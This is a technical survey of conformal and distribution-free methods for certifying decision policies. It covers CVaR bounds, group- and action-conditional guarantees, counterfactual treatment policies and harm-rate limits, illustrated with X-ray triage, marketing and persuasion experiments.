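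The experiments support the new method, but its proof is incomplete for CVaR. The bin counts are uniformly distributed before the calibration losses are known, but the method uses those losses to compute its bound. The proof is still complete for value at risk, which is a quantile, because the bin that contains the quantile of the new losses depends only on the counts. For CVaR, the sizes of the calibration losses also affect which sets of counts give the worst results, and the proof does not account for the dependence between these sizes and the counts.

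The same difficulty arises for an ordinary average, where mathematicians recently resolved it. As the batch of new patients grows, the shares in the bins behave like the n + 1 gaps that n random points create on a line of length 1. In 2005, Norbert Gaffke proposed a test that uses such gaps as weights. To bound the average loss, one appends the largest possible loss to the list of n calibration losses and averages the n + 1 values with these random weights. The upper bound is the level that this weighted average does not exceed with probability 1 − δ.

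Gaffke conjectured that the test is valid for every sample size and distribution, and Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem, which requires independent cases, and shows that in large samples the resulting interval is as narrow as the usual normal one. The paper also constructs a slightly better test, hence "inadmissible" in the title, but this test does not yet give generally shorter intervals.

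The method generalises several earlier ones. When every loss is 0 or 1, it gives the exact binomial bound on a failure rate. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) applied the same random weights to sorted calibration losses and showed that the expected value of the weighted average is the quantity conformal risk control compares with its target.

The theorem also gives the hospital a proved bound on CVaR, because CVaR becomes an ordinary average once the reserve is fixed. With 500 calibration cases that match the population and a reserve of 3 chosen in advance, Gaffke's method bounds CVaR at about 8.7 with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gave 14.5 for the same data and would need about 8,000 cases to reach 8.7. To try several reserves, the hospital can divide δ among them as before.

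*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) provides software that computes the interval from Gaffke's method in under a millisecond. For 30 cases with values of 0, ½ or 1, the nominal 95% interval contained the true mean at least 95.4% of the time for every distribution he tried. It was on average 37% shorter than an interval based on a band around the whole distribution, and 43% shorter than Hoeffding's. The usual Student interval was slightly shorter than Gaffke's, but for some distributions it contained the true mean only 31% of the time. When a sample misses a rare value, the estimated variance can be too small or even zero, which makes the Student interval too narrow.

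### Why averages need a known limit

None of these methods can bound an average loss unless the largest possible loss is known. Suppose one patient in 10,000 suffers a catastrophe with a loss of a million. A sample of 500 cases contains no such patient 95% of the time, and then looks the same as a sample from a hospital where catastrophes never happen. But the catastrophes add 100 to the average loss and 2,000 to the average over the worst 5% of cases. A larger loss would add more, so no finite bound computed from the sample alone can be valid for all distributions.

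A quantile doesn't have this problem. If a floor fails for 4% of patients, adding a catastrophe for one in 10,000 raises the failure rate to at most 4.01%, however large the loss. The rank rule depends only on which patients did worse than others.

To bound an average loss from above, the hospital needs a limit on the worst outcome but not on the best one. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* gives CVaR inequalities that need a limit on only one side and do not require a continuous distribution.

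In the X-ray example, the table sets the limit on the loss, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the table's largest entry. If the true loss from an untreated case is 200 and the table gives 10, a bound on CVaR can be far too low. Entering a very large number to be safe makes the bound too loose to be useful. Even if none of 500 calibration patients has a loss above 10, up to 0.6% of all patients could have a larger one, at 95% confidence. With a limit of 200, these patients could add 1.2 to the average loss and 24 to the average over the worst 5%.

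A hospital that cannot agree on a limit can instead certify a bound on how often catastrophes occur, which does not require putting a number on the harm. It defines in advance what counts as a catastrophe, such as sending home a patient with COVID-19, and applies the exact binomial bound to the number of catastrophes in the held-out sample. If there are none among 500 held-out patients, it can state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.6%.

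## Making the guarantee hold for each action and group

The certificates so far limit a failure rate averaged over all patients. Suppose a hospital promises everyone a utility of at least 7 and checks this on 900 adults and 100 children. The promise fails for 18 adults and 30 children. The overall failure rate is 4.8%, so the rank rule accepts the floor at α = 0.05, but the rate is 2% for adults and 30% for children.

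A group that makes up a share w of all patients can have a failure rate of up to α/w without violating the average condition. At α = 0.05, the failure rate can reach 100% in any group that makes up less than 5% of patients. The same limit applies to actions, so if a policy quarantines 3% of patients, all of them can fall below their floors. With the X-ray database's mix of diagnoses, the average condition would allow 29% of COVID-19 patients, or 79% of those with viral pneumonia, to fall below their floors.

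### Why no method can protect every individual

A guarantee for each X-ray x separately would prevent this, but Vovk proves in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that no useful method can provide one for every distribution from a finite sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof, which runs as follows for the X-ray example:

1. Suppose a method guarantees 95% coverage for every individual X-ray, whatever the distribution. Pick any X-ray x and any condition, say COVID-19.
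2. Imagine a second hospital with the same patients as the first, except that each new patient has a tiny probability ε of having exactly the X-ray x together with COVID-19. Nobody else has exactly this X-ray, so at the second hospital everyone with x has COVID-19. The method's set for x must therefore include COVID-19 with probability at least 95%.
3. With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, none of the n calibration cases at the second hospital is one of the added patients. For small ε this is almost certain, and the data then look just like data from the first hospital.
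4. So at the first hospital too, the set for x must include COVID-19 with probability at least 95%. The same goes for every other condition.

With four conditions, the set for x contains at least 3.8 of them on average, and all four with probability at least 80%. When it contains all four, no floor above 4 is possible. A hospital could meet the requirement without data by listing all four conditions 95% of the time and none otherwise. The result applies to every distribution in which exact X-rays never repeat, including easy ones, because the method has to allow for the second hospital even when it is used at the first.

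Hardly any digital image occurs twice, even though only finitely many are possible, so a hospital would have no cases for calibrating each one separately. The usual solution is to assume that patients with similar X-rays have similar probabilities. This can give approximate guarantees in large samples, but they are no longer distribution-free. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome at a given x.

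A weaker goal is to protect every group above a certain size. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a 95% guarantee for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to get this guarantee is to use ordinary prediction sets with 99.5% coverage. If the sets miss the true outcome for at most 0.5% of all patients, they miss it for at most 5% of any group that makes up at least 10% of them.

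They prove that no method can do much better. For numerical outcomes, the intervals must on average be at least 95% as long as the shortest ones with 99.5% coverage. The guarantee is hard to meet because it must hold for every group. In a large finite pool of patients, each X-ray identifies one patient, so the X-rays of the tenth of patients with the most surprising outcomes also form a group, and the method must cover 95% of these patients too. One cannot tell from a small sample whether the cases come from such a pool or from the full population.

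### Groups fixed beforehand

If the hospital names its groups in advance, it can make the guarantee hold for each group by applying the rank rule to each separately. If the new patient is a child, for example, that patient is exchangeable with the children in the calibration set, so the usual proof works within the group.

In the example above, suppose 28 of the 30 children with utilities below 7 were healthy and had a test, for a utility of 4, and the other two went home ill, for a utility of 0. The fifth-lowest utility among the 100 children is 4, so their floor is 4. If 20 adults have a utility of exactly 7 and all those with higher utilities have 8 or 10, the 45th-lowest utility among the 900 adults is 8. The average floor rises from 7 to 7.6 because the adults no longer share a floor with a group that does worse. Separate calibration can easily give a higher average floor than a single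 floor for everyone, though not higher than the best patient-specific floors that only have to meet the average condition.

At α = 0.05, a group with fewer than 19 calibration cases gets the lowest entry in the table as its floor. Collecting 19 cases from a group that makes up 1% of all patients takes about 1,900 cases in total. A floor based on only 19 cases is still rather unreliable, because its true failure rate can exceed 10% in up to 13.5% of calibration sets. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* advises against categories with fewer than about 100 cases.

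Groups may also overlap. A hospital might want one guarantee for children and another for women, and girls belong to both groups. Splitting patients by every combination of ten yes-or-no attributes would create 1,024 groups, most of them too small. Barber and colleagues instead calibrate each named group and give each patient the most cautious threshold among the groups they belong to. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, point out that this can be far too conservative, and fit all the thresholds together using the pinball loss:

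ℓ(θ, S) = (1 − α)(S − θ) if S ≥ θ, and α(θ − S) otherwise.

Here S is the score of a case's true outcome and θ is its threshold. At α = 0.05, raising θ by a small amount reduces the loss by 0.95 times that amount for each score above θ and increases it by 0.05 times that amount for each score below. These changes cancel when 95% of the scores lie below θ, so minimising the total loss gives the 95% quantile.

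For overlapping groups, each group gets its own number, and a patient's threshold is the sum of the numbers for the groups they belong to. At the minimum, the balance holds within every group. As in RAC, the fit includes the new patient with an assumed outcome. For independent cases and K groups, the result is

1 − α ≤ coverage in group G ≤ 1 − α + K/((n + 1)P(G)),

where the upper bound also requires scores without ties. Leaving the new patient out of the fit is simpler, but in simulations by Gibbs and colleagues coverage then fell noticeably short when there was one fitted number for every 10 to 20 cases.

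### Guarantees for each true condition

A hospital can also protect the patients who have a particular condition, such as COVID-19, without knowing who they are. For each condition y, it computes a threshold from the calibration patients who have y. A new patient's prediction set includes every condition whose score is at most that condition's threshold. The set includes COVID-19 for at least 95% of the patients who have it, so at least 95% of them reach their max-min floor.

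*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* tests this on a public collection of emails, with 999 calibration messages, a target error rate of 5% and eight random splits. With one threshold for all messages, the average error rate was 5.75% overall, but 3.64% for ordinary email and 9.06% for spam. With separate thresholds, the rates were 5.10% for ordinary email and 5.15% for spam. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to overlapping groups defined by both features and outcomes, such as children with pneumonia, and uses one fit for all new cases.

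Too few calibration cases of one condition can lower the floors of patients who don't have it. With 200 calibration cases from the X-ray database, about 13 would have viral pneumonia, fewer than the required 19. Every patient's set would then have to include viral pneumonia. No set could be just {Normal}, so the hospital could not send anyone home with a floor of 10.

A guarantee that holds for each condition may not hold for each action. Suppose that, among 900 healthy patients and 100 with COVID-19, 45 of the healthy patients and 95 of those with COVID-19 get the set {COVID-19}. If all the other healthy patients get correct sets, the failure rate is 5% in both groups. But the hospital quarantines the 140 patients with the set {COVID-19} and promises each a utility of 10, while 45 of them (32%) are healthy and get 2.

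### Why chosen actions are harder

If the hospital has already fixed its policy, a guarantee for each action is no harder to get than separate guarantees for children and adults, because the policy divides patients into groups in advance. In the earlier example with 99 patients, the policy sent 62 home and tested 37. At α = 0.05, the floor for patients sent home is the third-lowest utility in that group, which is 10. The floor for patients tested is the lowest utility in that group, which is 4.

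The difficulty arises when the hospital also uses the calibration cases to build the policy, because changing the prediction sets changes which patients get which action. Suppose the hospital quarantines 40 calibration patients with the set {COVID-19}, and four of them have something else, a failure rate of 10%. To reduce this rate, the hospital enlarges the sets, and 20 of the patients now have {COVID-19, Lung opacity}. Under the max-min rule, the hospital tests those 20 instead of quarantining them. If all four failures are among the 20 patients still in quarantine, the failure rate for quarantine rises to 20%.

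*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) deals with a related problem, coverage for cases that a rule picks out using the data, such as patients flagged for urgent care. Zhu and colleagues need more than this, because the guarantee has to hold for every action at once, so there is no unselected remainder to ignore. They require

P[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) | a(X) = a] ≥ 1 − α for every action a.

Under this condition, sets and policies are no longer fully equivalent. Prediction sets with enough coverage for each action still give a valid policy with the same average floor, but turning a policy into sets can break the guarantee. For example, a hospital might give antibiotics to two equally large groups. It promises the first group a floor of 10 and misses it 10% of the time, and promises the second a floor of 3 and never misses it. The miss rate for antibiotics is therefore 5% overall. The conversion described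 earlier moves the second group to testing, which has a better floor for that group. Only the first group still gets antibiotics, so the miss rate for antibiotics rises to 10%.

### One price per action

The method of Zhu and colleagues, Action-Conditional Risk-Averse Calibration (AC-RAC), replaces RAC's single price of coverage with a price λ_a for each action. For a patient x, let θ(x, t) again be the highest floor that some action reaches with probability t, and let a be that action. The patient gets the coverage t that maximises

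θ(x, t) + λ_a(t − (1 − α)).

The method penalises an action if its guarantee holds for this patient less often than the target rate, and rewards it if the guarantee holds more often. The penalty grows with a weight specific to that action.

In the two-patient example used to explain RAC, the policy for α = 0.05 tested Patient 2 and sent Patient 1 home with a promise that fails 10% of the time. A guarantee for each action rules this out, since everyone sent home is like Patient 1. If the multiplier for testing is 0, the multiplier for going home has to rise to 120 to bring Patient 1's score for going home, 10 − 0.05 × 120, down to 4, the score for testing. The hospital then tests both patients, and the average floor falls from 7 to 4.

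The guarantee still averages over the patients who get the same action. If for every patient like Patient 1 there were five patients with a 96% probability of being normal, the hospital could send all six home, because their average failure rate would be exactly 5%.

As in RAC, the method tries each possible condition for the new patient in turn, but it finds the prices differently. For each of the n + 1 cases and each action, it computes a score, which is the lowest price of that action at which the set includes the case's condition. It then chooses the prices that minimise the average pinball loss. Each case's loss depends only on the price and score of the action that the case receives at those prices.

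The numerical optimiser starts with all prices at 0. In each round, it works out which action each case receives. Let q_a be the share of cases that receive action a, and p_a the share of those cases whose sets contain the right condition. The optimiser adds η q_a(1 − α − p_a) to the price of a, where η is a step size, and sets any negative price to 0. This raises the price of an action when its coverage p_a is below 1 − α.

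### What the proof needs

The proof resembles that of Gibbs and colleagues. At a point where the loss is balanced for every action, each action has at least 95% coverage among the n + 1 cases. The cases are exchangeable, so the new patient is equally likely to be any of them, and the guarantee therefore holds for the new patient too.

The optimiser may not reach such a point. Zhu and colleagues prove that it converges, but the proof requires steps that gradually shrink, while their X-ray experiment uses a constant step size of 5 and stops after 300 rounds. The proof also relies on an inequality for convex functions, and this loss is not convex in general. The loss can also jump when a case switches from one action to another, so even its lowest point may lack the required balance.

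Rare actions are the most likely to be affected, because q_a multiplies every step. Suppose 2.7% of cases are in quarantine and 10% of the promises made to them fail. Each round adds 5 × 0.027 × 0.05, or about 0.007, to the penalty for quarantine, so 300 such rounds add about 2. If the penalty for testing is 0, the penalty for quarantine would have to reach 60 before testing, which has a floor of 7, became the better choice for a patient with a 90% probability of COVID-19 and a 10% probability of pneumonia.

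Even with a perfect optimiser, the proof as written does not establish the exact finite-sample guarantee. The prices depend on the condition assumed for the new patient, and the proof conditions on the action chosen using the prices for the patient's true condition. The hospital doesn't know the true condition, so it acts on a final set assembled from four separate fits, which can lead to a different action. With thousands of cases the four fits should be nearly identical, so the difference probably matters only for patients close to a switch between actions.

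A hospital that wants a complete proof can split its held-out data in two, fit the prices on one part, freeze the policy, and apply the rank rule to each action on the other part. This takes more data. If about 2,100 cases were split in half, an action given to 2.7% of patients would have about 29 cases in the second half, and its floor would be the lowest utility among them.

### Results on the X-rays

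Zhu and colleagues compared AC-RAC with the earlier methods on the X-ray task, with about 2,100 calibration cases and 4,234 test cases. The table shows how often three of the methods chose each action at α = 0.05:

| Action | Best response | RAC | AC-RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 44.45% | 30.94% | 4.87% |
| Antibiotics | 1.82% | 0.68% | 1.11% |
| Quarantine | 0% | 0% | 2.72% |
| Additional testing | 53.73% | 68.38% | 91.31% |

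Only AC-RAC chose quarantine, which it did in 115 test cases. Its failure rates were close to the target for all four actions, while the other methods were too cautious for some actions and not cautious enough for others. Critical errors fell from 3.99% of cases under RAC to 0.35% under AC-RAC, and AC-RAC's average certified utility was slightly lower than RAC's.

The table suggests that AC-RAC is much more conservative than RAC. It sent home 26 percentage points fewer patients, and since about 48% of the patients in the database are healthy, it sent home at most about one healthy patient in ten. Much of the drop in critical errors probably comes from testing nearly everyone. Zhu and colleagues take it as evidence that the method is not much more conservative that the mean size of the prediction sets rose only from 3.252 to 3.373. But the average does not reflect the drop in patients sent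 home. A patient is sent home only if the prediction set is {Normal}, so the sets of the patients AC-RAC no longer sent home must have grown by at least one condition each. That alone would raise the mean by 0.26. It rose by 0.12, so other patients' sets must have shrunk.

Zhu and colleagues also tested AC-RAC by making one unnamed action rarer in the calibration data. Under RAC, coverage for this action was 87.1%, although overall coverage was about 95%. AC-RAC raised it to 92.7% with the full data, where the action made up 5.3% of calibration cases, and to between 93.1% and 93.4% when that share was cut to 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%. This is a clear improvement but still below the theorem's 95% guarantee. The shortfall of about two points could be chance, since such an action has only a few hundred test cases, or the optimiser may have stopped too early.

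The stability is less reassuring than it looks, because a share of 0.1% is about two calibration cases, far too few to certify anything at α = 0.05. If coverage hardly changes when an action loses nearly all its cases, it probably depends mostly on the network's probabilities, which stayed the same.

On the film recommendation task, AC-RAC was the only method that kept the failure rate at or below the target both for recommending a film and for not recommending it. This addresses RAC's weakness, noted earlier, that its failures on this task all fall on the films it recommends. AC-RAC's average utility was within 5% of RAC's.

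The theorem also limits how cautious AC-RAC can be. For independent cases and scores without ties, coverage for action a is at most

1 − α + |A|/((n + 1)P(a)),

where |A| is the number of actions and P(a) is the probability of choosing a. With n = 2,117 and the frequencies above, the bounds are:

| Action | Expected calibration cases | Upper bound on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 103 | 98.9% |
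| Antibiotics | 23 | 112% |
| Quarantine | 58 | 102% |
| Additional testing | 1,933 | 95.2% |

For quarantine, the bound is 0.95 + 4/(2,118 × 0.0272), or about 1.02. Coverage cannot exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing out. The method could still be quarantining only patients for whom the promise never fails, and testing many others who could safely have had the higher floor. With quarantine this rare, the bound drops below 1 only with more than about 2,940 calibration cases, and reaching 0.96 takes about 14,700.

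## When the action changes the outcome

A patient's diagnosis does not depend on what the hospital does, so once the hospital knows the diagnosis, the utility table gives the result of every action. But a treatment can change the outcome, so if a patient takes a drug and recovers, nobody can tell whether they would have recovered without it. A hospital that wants to certify a new treatment policy therefore cannot look up the policy's results on held-out patients, because many of them received a different treatment from the one the policy would choose.

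### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write Y(a) for the outcome that a patient would have under action a. Every patient has one such potential outcome for each action, but only the one for the action taken ever becomes known. Four patients in a drug trial might look like this:

| Patient | Treatment | Outcome without the drug | Outcome with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drug | ? | Recovers |
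| 2 | None | Recovers | ? |
| 3 | Drug | ? | Stays ill |
| 4 | None | Stays ill | ? |

For the X-rays, Y(a) was the same for every action, so knowing one entry in a row was enough to fill in the rest. Here half of the entries are missing, and a larger trial would add rows without filling any of them in.

The safety condition becomes P[u(a(X), Y(a(X))) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1 − α. Suppose a new policy gives the drug to patients 1 and 2 only. The hospital knows what the outcomes would be for patients 1 and 4, because their treatment stays the same, but not for patients 2 and 3.

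### Why separate sets for each action are not enough

The max-min rule extends easily to potential outcomes. The hospital builds a prediction set C(x, a) for the outcome of each action and judges each action by the worst case in its set. Even if each action's sets contain that action's outcome for 90% of patients, the chosen action can fail much more often than 10% of the time.

Suppose each of two drugs either works, giving a utility of 10, or fails, giving 0. Standard care always gives 4.

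| Share of patients | Set for drug A | Set for drug B | Max-min choice and floor | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | {Works}, wrong | {Works, Fails} | Drug A, 10 | 0 |
| 10% | {Works, Fails} | {Works}, wrong | Drug B, 10 | 0 |
| 80% | {Works, Fails} | {Works, Fails} | Standard care, 4 | 4 |

Each drug's sets are right for 90% of patients. But the max-min rule gives a drug only to the patients for whom that drug's set is wrong, so 20% of all patients fall below their floor. With K actions whose outcomes are uncertain, the failure rate can reach Kα. The hospital could limit each action's error rate to α/K, but this makes the sets larger and the floors lower. This problem doesn't arise with a diagnosis, because one set covers the same outcome whichever action the hospital picks.

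Osama, Zachariah and Stoica (2020), in *Learning Robust Decision Policies from Observational Data*, use a rule of this kind. They compute an upper limit on the loss from each action and choose the action with the lowest limit. They prove that each action's limit holds with probability at least 1 − α, but they also claim this probability for the chosen action's limit, which does not follow from the proof. Even so, in their simulation of a blood pressure treatment, the chosen action's limit failed about as often as promised. Their rule also has the advantage of avoiding actions that few past patients like the new one received, because the limits for those actions rise to the highest possible loss.

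### Coverage under the policy that the sets induce

Yurui Zheng and Ying Jin, in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, instead require

P[Y(a(X)) ∈ C(X, a(X))] ≥ 1 − α,

where a(x) is the action that the max-min rule picks from these same sets. They call this policy-coupled coverage. With this coverage, the earlier proof that the max-min floor is a valid certificate works again. In the example with two drugs, this coverage is only 80%, so the sets do not qualify.

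The sets for the other actions don't have to be informative, so the hospital can enlarge them to include every outcome. This lowers those actions' floors, so the max-min choice stays the same. The enlarged sets have coverage of at least 1 − α under any policy, because whenever a policy departs from the max-min choice, the set for the action it takes includes every outcome. Zheng and Jin therefore find that requiring coverage under every policy does not reduce the best possible average floor. They also extend the equivalence theorem of Kiyani and colleagues to potential outcomes, showing that the best sets with policy-coupled coverage give as high an average floor as the best policy and certificate chosen directly.

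### A two-stage procedure with weights

Policy-coupled coverage is circular, since the sets determine the policy and the policy determines which outcomes the sets must cover. Zheng and Jin break the circle by settling the policy first and calibrating the floors afterwards. Their method, Policy-Coupled Risk-Averse Conformal Prediction (PC-RACP), divides the past cases into three parts:

1. On the first part, train a model that predicts the outcome of each action.
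2. On the second part, find the lowest price of coverage (as in RAC) at which average coverage is at least 1 − α according to the model. This price determines an action for every patient, and the policy does not change after this step.
3. On the third part, keep only the cases in which the past action matches the policy's choice.
4. Give each of these cases a weight of 1/π, where π is the probability with which a patient with the same x received that action.
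5. Find the lowest price at which the cases that reach their floor carry at least a share 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the new patient's own weight, which counts as a failure.
6. Give the new patient the policy's action and the floor for that price.

The last three steps amount to a weighted rank rule for a fixed policy. Raising the price can only lower the floors, so the hospital doesn't need RAC's separate search for each possible outcome.

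The weights matter when past doctors treated some patients differently from others. Suppose the third part holds 500 young and 500 old patients. The past action matches the new policy for 400 of the young patients and 100 of the old ones. Among these matches, 8 young and 12 old patients fall below their floor. The raw failure rate is 20 out of 500, or 4%. But the policy fails for 2% of young patients and 12% of old ones, so its true rate across the two equal groups is 7%. With weights of 1.25 for the young and 5 for the old, the failures have a total weight of 70 out of 1,000, which is also 7%.

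This works only if the past action was random given x, with known probabilities, and every action the policy may choose had some chance of being taken. A small chance makes the certificate weak. If only 1% of patients like the new one received the chosen drug, the new patient has a weight of 100. If the other patients' weights total 1,000, the new patient has 9% of the combined weight, so no price can satisfy the condition at α = 0.05. The coverage proof assumes that such a price exists, so when none does, a hospital should fall back on the lowest utility of the chosen action.

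The procedure also uses a lot of data, because it needs an extra split and then discards every calibration case with a different action. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the same trade-off in several earlier methods, where an extra split avoids the winner's curse but uses data less efficiently.

### The e-mail experiment

Zheng and Jin tested PC-RACP on a randomised marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. A third of them got no e-mail and the rest got an advertisement, and the outcome was whether they visited the shop's website. The utilities were:

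| Action | No visit | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| No e-mail | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| E-mail | 0.10 | 0.90 |

For α from 0.02 to 0.20, PC-RACP's coverage stayed close to the target, and its average floor was always higher than that of RAC, which ignores the effect of the e-mail. When α was small, both methods e-mailed almost nobody, but PC-RACP more often ruled out a visit for customers who got no e-mail, which raised their floor from 0.25 to 0.40. When α was larger, PC-RACP sent more e-mails than RAC, nearly always with a promised utility of 0.90.

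RAC was more cautious than necessary here, but ignoring the effect of an action can also break the guarantee. In a simulation with three actions and four outcomes, RAC's coverage fell slightly below the target because its policy changed how often each outcome occurred.

As with RAC, a higher average floor does not guarantee better decisions. Suppose a customer visits with probability 0.30 after an e-mail and 0.15 without one. At any price of coverage below about 0.91, PC-RACP e-mails this customer and sets a utility floor of 0.90, even though expected utility is 0.34 with the e-mail and 0.38 without it.

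### Limiting harm compared with no treatment

A utility floor does not limit how many patients would have been better off without treatment. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives the example of a treatment that helps 60% of people and harms the other 40% by the same amount. Treating everyone would still improve the average outcome.

They consider outcomes that are either good (1) or bad (0), and require

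P[Y(a(X)) < Y(0)] ≤ α,

where Y(0) is the outcome without treatment. The probability on the left is the harm rate. A policy harms a person if it treats them, their outcome is bad, and it would have been good without treatment.

No one can directly observe a treatment's harm rate, the share of people it harms, because that would require seeing each person's outcome both with and without the treatment. Suppose that 70% of patients in a very large trial recover with a drug and 50% recover without it. The drug may help 20% and harm nobody, or it may help 50% and harm 30%. Both cases produce the same trial data. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) states the general result that even a randomised trial does not determine the harm rate, unless the recorded features perfectly predict the outcome with treatment or the outcome without it. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds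 for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that a trial does not determine the probability of benefit either, and that people often misunderstand this.

A trial does, however, put an upper limit on harm. Let μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) be the probabilities of a good outcome with and without treatment. Kallus proved in *What's the Harm?* (2022) that the tightest limit on the probability of harm for patients with features x is

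γ(x) = min{1 − μ₁(x), μ₀(x)}.

Without features, the limit on harm in the example is min{0.3, 0.5} = 30%. Suppose the patients fall into two equal groups. In the first, 100% recover with the drug and 90% without it. In the second, 40% recover with the drug and 10% without it. The overall rates are still 70% and 50%, but the limits for the two groups are 0% and 10%, so the drug harms at most 5% of all patients.

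### Proxy labels and p-values

Jin and Egami's method, conformal policy learning, flags everyone the treatment might harm. These are the treated people with a bad outcome and the untreated people with a good one, such as patients 2 and 3 in the first table. The flagged group includes everyone the treatment would harm and many people it would not.

The method then ranks people by estimated benefit divided by estimated γ(x), using outcome models trained on separate data. For a new person, it computes

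p = (1 + number of flagged calibration cases ranked at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration cases).

It treats the person if p ≤ α and the models predict a benefit.

Suppose first that the flags marked exactly the people whom the treatment would harm. With 399 calibration cases and α = 0.025, the method would treat a new person from this group only if they ranked among the group's top ten in the combined 400 people. At most ten people meet that condition, and the new person is equally likely to be any of the 400, so the probability that the method treats and harms them is at most 10/400, or 2.5%. The real flags also mark other people, which can only raise p and lead to fewer treatments, so the guarantee holds however bad the outcome models are.

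The extra flags make the method more cautious. Among people with features x, the flagged share is 1 − μ₁(x) for those who had the treatment and μ₀(x) for those who did not. The smaller of these shares is γ(x). The method therefore calibrates on treated cases where the models predict that 1 − μ₁(x) is smaller, and on untreated cases elsewhere. If it chooses the wrong arm, it treats fewer people, but the guarantee still holds. With accurate models and large samples, the average outcome approaches the best that any policy with a worst-case harm rate of at most α can achieve.

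In simulations with a target harm rate of 10%, conformal policy learning stayed at or below the target, while three other methods went well above it. One of the three assumes that people who do well with treatment also tend to do well without it. The simulation put that method at a disadvantage because it used the opposite relationship to produce as much harm as possible.

The harm rate averages over everyone, including people who get no treatment. Treating a random 2.5% of people therefore meets a 2.5% limit even if the treatment harms every one of them. The harm rate also does not measure how badly each person is harmed. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with sequences of decisions, measures the size of the loss as well as its frequency, but its limit on the harm rate needs further assumptions about the data.

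### AI conversations against conspiracy beliefs

Jin and Egami applied their method to an experiment that Costello and colleagues published in 2024. Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed in and rated their belief. They then talked to a GPT model, which either tried to talk them out of the theory or had a neutral conversation. The persuasive conversations reduced belief by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

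Jin and Egami call the outcome good if the belief score was below 50 afterwards. They used 80% of participants for training and calibration and tested the policies on the remaining 667, with a harm limit of 2.5%:

| Policy | People treated | Estimated upper limit on harm | Estimated share below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
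| Conformal, aiming for the best average outcome | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Conformal, aiming to treat the most people | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |

The conformal policies met the 2.5% limit while treating over 90% of participants. The 3.9% figure for treating everyone is an upper bound on the share who would be harmed, and the true share could be zero. The estimates also have standard errors of about one percentage point, so the data don't clearly show that treating everyone would exceed the limit.

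Among 667 people, the first conformal policy leaves about 13 fewer with a score below 50 than treating everyone does, and it prevents harm to at most about ten. The trade is worthwhile only if harming someone is worse than failing to help someone else. What counts as harm also depends on the cut-off at 50. A person who would score 49 after a neutral conversation and 51 after a persuasive one counts as harmed, but a person who would score 60 after the neutral one and 90 after the persuasive one does not.

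### Randomised and observational data

In a randomised experiment, the researchers know the probability of each treatment because they set it. In observational data, such as hospital records, they have to estimate it. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, construct prediction sets that have exact average coverage in completely randomised or stratified experiments if everyone takes the treatment assigned to them. With observational data, coverage is approximately right if either the treatment probabilities or the quantiles of the potential outcomes are estimated accurately, a property called double robustness.

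| Guarantee | Randomised, known probabilities | Observational, estimated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The set for one action covers its outcome | Exact at any sample size | Approximate if either model is accurate |
| The chosen action reaches its floor (PC-RACP) | Exact at any sample size | No theorem |
| The harm rate is at most α | Exact at any sample size | In the large-sample limit, if either model is accurate |

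The exact guarantees are marginal. For PC-RACP, Zheng and Jin suggest using estimated probabilities and expect earlier robustness results to carry over. For the harm rate, Jin and Egami adjust the estimated weights so that the weighted calibration cases resemble the whole sample in features that matter for harm. In their simulations with a 5% limit, the harm rate could moderately exceed that limit when both models were wrong.

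All the observational guarantees also assume that x includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave a drug to patients who looked frail and nobody recorded frailty, treated and untreated patients with the same x are not comparable. More data of the same kind would not reveal or fix the problem.

### Outcomes recorded only for some cases

A similar problem arises when past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. If the decision depended only on recorded features, and every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan, weighting the observed cases can correct for the missing ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses these two conditions to compare algorithms with human decisions. If the human saw information that isn't in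 the records, the paper derives only a range of possible answers, and only for certain loss functions.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) derives such a range for conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst cases. The user sets a number Γ that limits how much the odds of an outcome can differ between hidden and recorded cases with the same x. At Γ = 1 the odds are the same. To find the upper bound, the method takes each candidate reserve in the formula for conditional value at risk and gives hidden cases the highest allowed probability of whichever outcome causes the larger loss. It then minimises over the reserve. The lower bound uses the lowest allowed probability instead.

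Suppose the bank sees half of all outcomes, 10% of these are defaults, and a default counts as a loss of 1. With Γ = 2, the default rate among the hidden cases can be from 5.3% to 18.2%, so the overall rate is between 7.6% and 14.1%. The average loss over the worst 20% of cases is then between 0.38 and 0.70. Mansouri proves that every value in such a range is compatible with the data, so only more information or stronger assumptions can narrow it. In one set of simulations, increasing the number of cases from 1,000 to 100,000 reduced the width of the certified interval from 0.61 to 0.15, but adding more cases could never have reduced it below 0.095.

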